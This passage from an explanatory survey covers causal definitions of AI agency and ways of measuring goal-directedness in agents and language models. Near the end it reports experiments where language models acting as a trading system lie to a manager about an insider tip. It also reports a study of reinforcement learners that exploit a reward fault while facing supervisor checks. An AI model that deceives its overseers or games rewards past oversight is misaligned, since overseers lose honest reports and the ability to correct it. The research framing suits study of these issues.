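The discovery procedure instead finds two agents, because the actor's rule adapts for the sake of $Y$ and the critic's for the sake of $W$. With the critic's estimates held fixed, how posts affect opinions makes no difference to the actor. It does matter to the critic, which needs to predict clicks. This diagram is correct, but the theorems about a single agent's incentives do not apply to it. Kenton and colleagues say researchers would need to develop a multi-agent incentive concept that captures the influence the actor and critic exert together.

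They also offer a coarser diagram with only the post, the opinion and the reward, connected by $A \to S \to R$. It has one agent, which chooses the post and has the reward as its utility. The path from decision to utility now runs through opinion, so the incentives to influence the opinion and the reward both reappear.

### When two agents count as one

Kenton and colleagues do not explain what entitles a modeller to leave out the critic. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply an argument based on causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one. The modeller specifies which detailed variables each simple variable stands for, a function $\tau$ that translates their values, and a function $\omega$ that translates interventions on mechanisms. The simple model $\mathcal{M}^*$ is a valid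 abstraction of the detailed model $\mathcal{M}$ if

$$P_{\mathcal{M};\, i}(\tau(V)) = P_{\mathcal{M}^*;\, \omega(i)}(V^*)$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate, including no intervention at all. In words, it makes no difference whether we intervene in the detailed model and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the simple model. If a model has several equilibria, the two sets of possible distributions must match.

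In the recommender, the translation keeps the post, the opinion and the reward unchanged and omits everything else. Suppose an experimenter swaps the effects of the two posts on opinion. In the detailed model, the critic revises its estimates to 0.42 and 0.78, and the actor switches to the apolitical post. In the simple model, a single agent compares the same two click rates and makes the same switch. The two models also agree under every other translatable intervention. The simple model, whose one agent maximises clicks, is therefore a valid abstraction of the detailed model, even though neither the actor nor the critic maximises clicks.

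The proof assumes that the critic's estimates are accurate for both posts, but the critic's utility penalises only errors about the post that the actor shows. Suppose the actor always shows the apolitical post, and the critic estimates 0.42 clicks for it and 0.10 for the political one. Neither the actor nor the critic can gain by changing only its own rule, so this is a Nash equilibrium, although the system gets 0.42 clicks when it could get 0.78. The coarser diagram would be wrong about a system stuck at this equilibrium. It is appropriate only if the system tries both posts often enough in training for the critic to learn about both.

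### Partners who share a utility

The discovery procedure assumes that different agents do not share a utility. This excludes assistance games, in which a robot and a human have the same utility but only the human knows the human's preferences. The robot observes the human acting on those preferences. Kenton and colleagues believe that their procedure would draw the right mechanised graph, but it would assign every decision to one agent because terminal edges connect them all to the same utility. The resulting diagram hides the robot's ignorance of what the human wants, which is what makes the game interesting.

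Kenton and colleagues suggest using sufficient recall to tell whether two decisions belong to one agent or to two. In the earlier example of the coin and the note, two people who made one decision each would have sufficient recall, but a single agent making both would not. However, this method would also split that forgetful agent into two, even though it makes both decisions.

Causal abstraction gives a different reason not to automatically merge partners into a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same utility, which is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if they differ. Neither agent gains by switching alone when both choose 0 or when both choose 1, so both outcomes are equilibria. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. The two models have different sets of outcomes, so one is not an abstraction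 of the other.

If each agent instead assumed that its partner would adapt to its choice, both would choose 1, and the pair would behave like a single agent. Whether two agents with a common goal amount to one therefore also depends on how each expects the other to respond.

### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulate five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and the question is whether one can predict the result by treating the country as a single agent. A citizen's utility is

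$$a q - b q^2 - d Q^2,$$

where $q$ is the country's own pollution, $Q$ is the world total, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ vary between citizens. In the detailed model, all the citizens are players in one large game. In the simple model there are five players, each with a utility of the same form but with coefficients $A$, $B$ and $D$ for the whole country. Setting the derivative to zero gives the country's best choice,

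$$q = \frac{A}{2B} - \frac{D}{B}\,Q.$$

The experimenters lowered the coefficient $a$ by various amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign against pollution might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to translate the changes into new values of $A/B$ for each country, then predicted pollution for 500 new interventions. As a baseline, they assumed that the interventions would not change pollution.

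They repeated this for three voting systems. In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, payments give citizens an incentive to report their preferences truthfully, and the country chooses the level that maximises their total utility. In median voting, the country adopts the median vote. In the third system, a randomly selected citizen of each country decides. The table gives the average error, summed over the five countries.

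| | VCG | Median voting | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the five-agent model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Reduction in error | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

The VCG result is mainly a check on the method. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives a formula of the same form as each country's utility, so the five-agent model is exact by construction, and the remaining error comes from imperfect learning. Median voting is a more informative test, because a country's median vote may not maximise any utility of that form. But the simulation draws citizens' coefficients evenly from limited ranges, so the median citizen probably resembles the average one. A country split into two camps of nearly equal size could be harder to predict, because a few citizens changing their minds could move the median from one camp to the other.

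Under the random dictator system, once chance has selected the five dictators, each country behaves exactly like an agent with its dictator's utility, but that utility can change from one draw to the next. The baseline error is almost four times as large as for the other systems, which suggests that much of the error comes from the draw itself. No model that predicts a single number could eliminate that part of the error. The result therefore shows that a country run this way is not one agent with fixed preferences, but it doesn't show that the country's behaviour on a given occasion is aimless.

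The same citizens appear in all three simulations, so whether a group acts like an agent depends partly on how it combines its members' preferences. A group can also be more or less like an agent, and a prediction error can measure the degree. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a deliberately simple proof of concept.

### An agent that the procedure misses

The discovery procedure can also overlook an agent whose utility is not downstream of its decision. Suppose a diner books a table without knowing how carefully the restaurant will cook that evening. The cooking affects the diner's enjoyment, and the booking affects both that enjoyment and the restaurant's income. The cooking on any one evening doesn't affect that evening's income, because the diner has already booked. But diners' booking habits depend on how the restaurant usually cooks, so its cooking rule does affect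 its income.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a game with this structure. Their procedure identifies the player in the diner's position as an agent, but treats the other agent's decision and utility as chance variables. The procedure's assumptions exclude agents that choose a decision rule for its effect on others. Functional decision theory recommends this reasoning, and a real restaurant can learn it from experience. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents will learn to influence others through their decision rules, and how to detect those that do.

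### How the choice of variables changes the labels

Even when the procedure works as intended, its answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines the thermometer, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. The designer would draw a different blueprint if manufacturers interpreted blueprints differently or if people measured temperature on another scale. Three modellers who include different variables get these labels:

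| Variables included | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correctness of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| Thermometer and correctness | – | Decision | Utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | Decision | Utility | – |

In general, if the model omits a utility, the procedure labels the utility's parents as utilities, and if it omits a decision, the procedure labels the decision's children as decisions. For example, in the version of the recommender model where only opinion affects clicks, a modeller might leave out clicks. The recommender's rule would still adapt to how posts change opinions, but the model would have no variable downstream of opinion to explain why. The procedure would then label opinion as a utility, and the recommender would seem to value polarisation for its own sake.

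No algorithm chooses the variables, but Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include things that an agent may influence or care about, and to know how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism. The variables should also be logically independent, so that the value of one never rules out a value of another by definition. Utility nodes can violate this rule. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, one agent wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer, so each agent's utility determines the other's without causing it. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore represent utilities as functions of the variables instead of as nodes.

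### Agents that want nothing

Anything also counts as an agent if its utility can be constant. If every outcome is worth 0, every policy is optimal, including a rock's "policy" of lying still. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that calling the rock an agent leads to no false predictions, but object that it leads to no useful ones. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that responds rationally to its utility and whose decision rule differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

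This excludes the rock, but the clockwork toy that turns towards the cold still counts as a non-trivial agent, because its rule changes when the experimenter moves the cheese and the cooling unit, and every rule is optimal for a constant utility. Kenton and colleagues' test for terminal edges excludes both the rock and the toy. It requires the rule to change because of what the action achieves, and an agent that values all outcomes equally has no reason to change its rule.

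Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent under certain conditions. If every member follows a rule that never adapts, the group is not a non-trivial agent in any simple model that keeps all the detail about what the group responds to and whose mechanism settings all correspond to settings in the detailed model. If that detail is lost, a fixed rule can appear to adapt. Suppose a heater comes on below 15 degrees, but the simple model records only whether a room is below 18. If half of the rooms below 18 are also below 15 in a mild winter, and nine in ten are in a harsh winter, the heater comes on in 50% of the rooms below 18 in the mild winter and 90% in the harsh one, so its rule appears to change in the simple model.

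### Is agency subjective?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that every judgement about agency depends on a frame, meaning a set of prior choices by the observer. The paper starts from four common requirements for agency and claims that each needs such a choice:

- **A boundary.** A stick can count as part of the person who wields it or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning system around a whole neural network or only its last few layers.
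- **Being the source of its own actions.** Here the paper relies on Kenton and colleagues' point that the result depends on the causal variables.
- **A goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself must change.

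The paper makes a good case that an observer must choose a frame, but not that every frame is equally good, so it goes too far in calling these choices arbitrary. For example, the diagram with the critic as the only agent wrongly implies that the system has no reason to influence opinions, and treating a country ruled by random dictators as one agent with fixed preferences predicts its pollution badly. The paper leaves open how to choose a frame, but mentions Dennett's idea of adopting whichever view is most useful. It doesn't formally define a frame or formally prove its main claim.

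Agency can depend on a frame and still be a matter of fact. A passenger on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground and not at all relative to the seat, and both are facts. Similarly, the three thermometer modellers use different labels because a label describes a variable's role among the others in the model, but they have no reason to disagree about the result of any experiment.

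The comparison with speed is imperfect because physics has an exact rule for converting speeds from one frame to another. Causal abstraction does something similar for the actor-critic system, but only after the modeller has decided which interventions matter and how to translate them. Jørgensen and colleagues put few restrictions on the translation and expect the context to supply others. The modeller therefore still has to use some judgement, though one can test its consequences.

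More than one diagram of the same system can be accurate. A diagram with an actor and a critic and a diagram with a single agent can both correctly predict which posts users will see, but the existing theorems can be used to detect the incentive to influence opinions only in the single-agent diagram. A designer worried about manipulation should therefore analyse the whole system as well as its parts.

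## Measuring how strongly behaviour is directed at a goal

The procedure in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is an agent. Suppose one mouse always heads for the cheese, while another does so only 80% of the time. If both would turn round when the cheese moved, both adapt their behaviour, and the procedure doesn't measure how much more reliably the first pursues the cheese. The theorem behind the procedure assumes that agents respond optimally, so it doesn't strictly cover the second mouse. Trained AI models are usually imperfect too, so it is natural to ask how goal-directed they are.

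*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises that function. The observer hypothesises the utility function, so the model doesn't have to start with a utility node or include mechanism variables.

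### From a goal to a prediction

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right equally often and heads for it 80% of the time. The hypothesis is that the mouse gets a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it.

To test the hypothesis, we need to know how an imperfect cheese-seeker would behave. For each expected utility that some policy can attain, the method takes the most random policy that attains it. This assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

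$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])},$$

where $s$ is what the agent observes, $d$ is the option it takes and $d'$ ranges over all its options. The number $\beta$ measures competence. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the policy takes the best option more and more often. A negative $\beta$ favours the worst option.

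Let $\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal{U}}$ be the set of all these policies for the utility function $\mathcal{U}$, and let $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ be the number of options at decision $D$. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal{U}}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}^D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

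The first logarithm is high when $\pi'$ gives high probability to what the system does. The second is what we would get by guessing at random. We add up the difference over all decisions, average it over the system's behaviour, and choose the $\pi'$ that predicts best.

For the mouse, the best choice is $\beta = \log 2$. The model then heads for the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8 and has an expected utility of 0.6, just like the mouse. The score is

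$$0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19.$$

The score measures evidence. Over ten trials it adds up to about 1.9 on average, which makes the behaviour roughly seven times as likely under the cheese hypothesis as under random choice. Other mice in the same grid would score as follows:

| Behaviour | Score towards cheese |
|---|---|
| Always heads for the cheese | 0.69 |
| Heads for it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
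| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes right is perfectly predictable, but knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict what it will do. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese gets the top score, because reliable failure is no more likely to be an accident than reliable success. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* notes that one could make the score negative in such cases.

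The maximum score for a choice between two options is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and each further such decision raises the maximum by the same amount, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable. Rescaling the utility function does not change the score, because $\beta$ adjusts to compensate.

The measure always compares behaviour with random choice. If the cheese were always on the right, a mouse that went right out of habit would therefore score 0.69, the same as a mouse that wanted cheese. Orseau and colleagues used a harder test, comparing goals with mechanical rules as explanations of behaviour.

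### When the goal is unknown

We often suspect that a system is trying to influence something but don't know in which direction. In that case, we can calculate the score for every utility function in some class, such as all functions of certain target variables, and take the highest. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, we only need to consider whether the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it or doesn't care.

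The score depends heavily on which variables we choose as the target. Any deterministic policy has the maximum score towards its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. A language model's score towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. If we leave out a variable that the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

One theorem is that if a set of variables $S$ d-separates the decisions from the target $T$, the score towards $S$ is at least as high as the score towards $T$. For example, if a mouse's moves affect whether it eats only through where it ends up, the mouse is at least as goal-directed towards its position as towards eating. An observer can therefore look for evidence of a goal far in the future in the nearer consequences of behaviour.

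In longer tasks, an algorithm finds $\beta$ iteratively, raising it if the real system gets more utility than the model policy and lowering it if the system gets less. When the goal is unknown, the algorithm also adjusts a neural network that represents the utility function. This search can stop at a local optimum, so the result is only a lower bound.

The paper's experiments use CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. The goal is worth 10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each version:

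| Goal squares | Score towards the true reward | Highest score found for any reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score towards the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets larger, because more policies do well and doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. The score found by searching over possible rewards stays high, because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts it better than the true reward does. With one goal square, every reward the search found fitted worse than the true one, so the search had probably got stuck.

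In another experiment, the agent took random actions some of the time. At 10% random actions, it scored 2.4 towards the true reward and 26.1 towards the best reward found, and at 50% the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The agent with 10% random actions was nearly optimal but scored only 2.4 towards the true reward, probably because the model policies rarely make costly mistakes, whereas this agent was as likely to step off the cliff by mistake as to make a harmless detour. The score thus also depends on whether a system's mistakes follow the same pattern as those of the model policies.

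### Missing cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections are variations on the mouse example.

In one variation, the grid contains no cheese, and the score for goal-directedness is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard argue instead that all ways of moving are equally good for finding the cheese, so wandering looks the same as optimal pursuit, and any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that the score is zero whenever a system's decisions cannot affect the utility. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random one is uniform, and the goal predicts no better than chance. Constant utilities score zero for the same reason.

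Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But a score of zero means the behaviour gives no evidence for the goal, whatever other behaviours would have scored. The measure is still open to the narrower objection that it cannot distinguish lacking a goal from lacking the means to pursue it, since a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that doesn't care about it both score zero here.

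In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard suspect that the result depends on how one formalises this case. The theorem as stated requires a diagram with no path from the decision to the utility, and here one could draw a path through the mouse's position. However, the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. Both moves lead to the black hole, so $\pi_\beta$ gives each probability one half for any $\beta$, and the score is zero with or without the path. The score could be positive only if the modeller added another target, such as the route the mouse takes.

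The objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese or just a full stomach. If the grid contains only cheddar, "wants cheddar" and "wants cheese" predict the same behaviour and get the same score. Putting cheddar on one side and brie on the other would distinguish the two goals, because a mouse that always chose the cheddar would score 0.69 towards cheddar and zero towards cheese in general. But any such experiment leaves some finer distinction untested.

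The measure can rank precise hypotheses about a policy's goal by how well they fit, but the best-fitting hypothesis can be wrong. In CliffWorld with four goal squares, a policy that was optimal for reaching any of them scored 18.9 towards that goal, but 35.4 towards a narrower goal it had not been given.

The last variation adds a second mouse. Each mouse's best move may depend on what the other does, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this leads to cycles and to calculations that quickly become intractable. To score only one mouse, we can avoid the cycles by holding the other's policy fixed and treating it as part of the environment.

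However, the score then depends on how the other mouse behaves. Suppose there is cheese on both sides, but a mouse gets cheese only if it is alone on its side. If the second mouse goes right 90% of the time, a first mouse that always goes left is following the only optimal policy and scores 0.69. If the second mouse chooses at random, both sides are equally good and the same behaviour scores zero. A score measured with one partner may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour with another, especially if the two adapt to each other. This part of the objection still holds, as does the problem of computation in large games.

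### Ability and effort in language models

A system may also do badly because a task is too hard for it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. Their measure is

$$\frac{\bar{R}_{\text{model}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{able}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}},$$

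where each $\bar{R}$ is an average total reward. The model earns $\bar{R}_{\text{model}}$, random choice earns $\bar{R}_{\text{random}}$, and $\bar{R}_{\text{able}}$ is the most that any policy with the model's relevant abilities could earn. A score of 1 means that the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

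In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block any number of times, but the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 10 cm block, the typical error is 1 cm for one reading and 0.5 cm for the average of four.

To estimate the model's ability, Everitt and colleagues separately ask it to find the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. In an invented example with four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the tallest pair is 17 cm. If the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model averages 16.2 cm, the score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

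A second task gives the model the heights and asks it to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task also requires the model to build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and Wikipedia passages sometimes distract it. The last task combines measuring, planning and building. For each task, the researchers test the component skills separately, including listing possible arrangements and picking the best one.

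They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so.

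The scores differed from plain performance. No model did the third task perfectly, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when tested on that step alone, but they did no better than other models at the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, but they were still well short of what its abilities allowed.

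Models getting worse in long conversations can't fully explain the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the same steps themselves, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

This interpretation still requires some assumptions. A model might know how to do each step but not see how to combine them, although judging by the logs, this seems to have rarely been the problem. Training may also have rewarded short answers, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing a different objective rather than lacking one. The study also left out models that reason at length before answering, which are now common, because they often invented the environment's replies.

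Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that a measure that accounts for ability could help with the black hole. But the formula is undefined in that case, because its numerator and denominator are both zero when no policy does better than chance.

### Evidence from inside the model

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, train a classifier to distinguish policies optimised for randomly chosen rewards from policies drawn at random, so they don't need to test for a particular goal. A policy's score is the classifier's odds that it came from optimisation, so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A stricter version compares policies optimised for sparse rewards, which only a few states provide, with policies optimised for rewards spread over many states, because sparse rewards should require more planning ahead.

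They also apply the idea to the internal activations of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on a single random word fragment (token) of each solution to a maths problem, as an analogue of sparse reward, and others on every token. A classifier could tell the two groups apart, even when it had been trained on a different set of maths problems. This shows that the two kinds of training leave different traces. They assume that the trace of sparse training is goal-directedness, but the experiment doesn't test this.

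Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such probes can find goals, since different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify a network's task from its weights. But this shows only that goals are hard to compare across separately trained networks, which is not a problem for a probe trained on the activations of a single model.

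*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model sees a text version of a maze and moves one square at a time towards a goal. The mazes range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and vary in wall density.

The model made optimal moves less often in larger and denser mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training data that keys usually matter in games.

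The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. In 11 by 11 mazes, a simple linear probe was right for only 39% of squares, but a small neural network was right for about 76%. The network typically placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was less accurate about the walls. Its output gives a rough map of what the model may believe about the maze, so the researchers could check whether the model's mistakes made sense given those beliefs.

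| Maze size | Moves optimal in the true maze | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Suboptimal moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the suboptimal moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But there are only four directions, so some wrong moves would fit the map by chance. The true maze also explains the model's moves better than the decoded map does at every maze size, which is surprising if the map shows what the model acts on. The researchers attribute this to using only the single most likely position for the model and for the goal. When they allowed several candidate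 positions, the map explained more moves than the true maze did, but extra positions also make any move more likely to count as optimal.

Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves. The best one predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time just before the model began to reason and 66.5% of the time afterwards. It was better at predicting the first five moves together before the reasoning than after, getting all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The map was less accurate after reasoning, with about 60% of squares correct instead of 75%. Reasoning seems to replace information about the whole maze with information about the next step.

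The behavioural and internal evidence broadly agree, but they are only correlated. To test for a causal link, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with those from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the maze or just before the move. Replacing activations in a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. A probe can therefore find information about the goal in a place where changing it doesn't affect the model's moves.

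### What a high score means

A high MEG score can mislead, as the recommender example shows. The recommender always shows political posts, which is the only optimal policy for getting clicks, so its MEG score towards clicks is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two posts. But this is also the only optimal policy for polarising users, so its score towards polarisation is 0.69 as well. The polarisation score is the same even in the version where clicks depend only on the post and polarisation is just a side effect.

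To separate these explanations, we can use the test of adaptation again: change how posts affect opinions, retrain the system, and see whether its policy changes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that applying the measure under such interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leaves this to future work.

A system need not represent a goal internally, even if that goal predicts its behaviour under every intervention. MEG depends only on the policy, so a table that listed the best move for every position in every maze would score as highly as a program that represented the goal and planned a route to it.

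## Applying the definitions to trained models

Under the causal definition, a table of the best moves in a maze is not an agent, because it would still list the same moves if their effects changed. In general, a trained network whose weights no longer change is not an agent either.

### The trained model and the process that trained it

A thermostat would keep following the same rule if the heater began to cool the room. But as Kenton and colleagues point out, designers who knew about this change would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat and its design process adapt as a whole, so they form an agent, but the thermostat alone is not one. Likewise, most policies learned by reinforcement learning would change only if someone retrained them, so the agent is the training process together with the policy it produces.

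Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight, because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. A frozen recommender that shows political posts because they polarised users during training is not itself an agent, but it still polarises users. Testing whether it adapts requires retraining it, because the frozen version follows the same rule whatever effect the posts have.

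### Adapting to a sentence in a prompt

Language models are harder to classify. Their weights are usually frozen while people use them, but a model can still change its behavior when its prompt describes a change in the effects of its actions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* formally describes systems that adapt without retraining. Their policy has the form $\pi(d \mid \mathrm{pa}^D, \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ describes how the environment has changed. Each value of $\sigma$ gives a different decision rule, but the function $\pi$ stays the same.

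Whether such a system counts as an agent depends on how one models the description. If the description is treated as an ordinary observation, the system has one fixed decision rule, like the mouse that sees the cheese before it moves. If it is treated as information about a mechanism, the decision rule adapts. The second approach is more useful for finding out why a language model acts as it does, because an experimenter can then change the consequences of an action and see whether the language model still takes it.

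*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports experiments of this kind on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that has traded on a confidential tip about a merger. Alpha must then say whether it received non-public information before the announcement. In one version, Amy, the manager who reads the answer, does not know about the tip. In the other, she already knows, so a lie cannot mislead her.

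Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer before it selected one. With no money at stake, this preference was stronger when Amy did not know about the tip, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. The models therefore adapted to whether a lie could work. But the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when the question was phrased positively, and only 8 points and 1 point when it was phrased negatively.

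In another experiment, some prompts told Alpha to maximise quarterly returns. Concealing the tip preserved Alpha's gains in one condition and lost them in the other, so a system that pursued returns should conceal the tip only in the first. But the instruction increased concealment in both. With positively phrased questions, the increase for Gemma was 12 points when concealment preserved the gains and 3 points when it lost them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points.

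This suggests that the models were not simply pursuing the stated goal. However, in these conditions, Shkolnikov's checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below his own standard, and he treats the comparison as exploratory. The models may have failed to adapt because they had not registered the payoffs, just as a mouse that wants cheese will not adapt to a change in the ice that it has not noticed.

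### When a model does something its task does not reward

The graphical criteria for incentives describe what all optimal policies have in common, given a known utility. But a trained model may be far from optimal, or it may tend toward something its task does not reward.

Arghal and colleagues found that a language model sometimes fetched a useless key. They also tested it in mazes with two equally short paths to the goal and a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present, compared with 76% in identical mazes without it. A diagram of this task would contain no path from holding the key to utility, so it would admit no instrumental control incentive on the key. That is correct for an optimal agent but does not predict this model's behavior.

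A model's training data can sometimes explain why its behaviour departs from its incentives. The learning algorithm can also cause this gap, because some algorithms do not converge on the policy with the highest reward, however long they train.

### Agents whose actions are overridden

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents that do not always carry out the action they choose, for example because a supervisor intervenes or a motor is damaged. The paper adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to the usual model of reinforcement learning, which gives the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Because this function takes the whole policy as input, it can represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent act.

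They compared four learning algorithms. Three of these keep a table of values $Q(s, a)$, which estimate the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the algorithm moves the relevant entry towards

$$R + \gamma\, Q(S', A'),$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $S'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The algorithms differ in the next action $A'$ that they use for this calculation:

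- **Q-learning** uses the action with the highest estimated value.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if somebody will override it.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that actually takes place after any override.

The fourth algorithm, an **evolution strategy**, has no such table. It tries variations of the whole policy and favours those that collect the most reward.

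Q-learning and virtual Sarsa calculate future rewards as if nobody will ever override the agent. Langlois and Everitt prove that both converge on the values that would be correct without overrides, provided every action keeps occurring in every state. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the current action. The evolution strategy accounts for all overrides because it evaluates policies only by the reward they earn.

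To show the difference, Langlois and Everitt built an environment with a faulty reward. The agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it goes to the other place. In the simulation, it gets 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting the fault. In reality, it gets 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the fault there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. The last column of the table is calculated from these payoffs.

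| Algorithm | Chooses to work in | Behaviour in simulation | Intended behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
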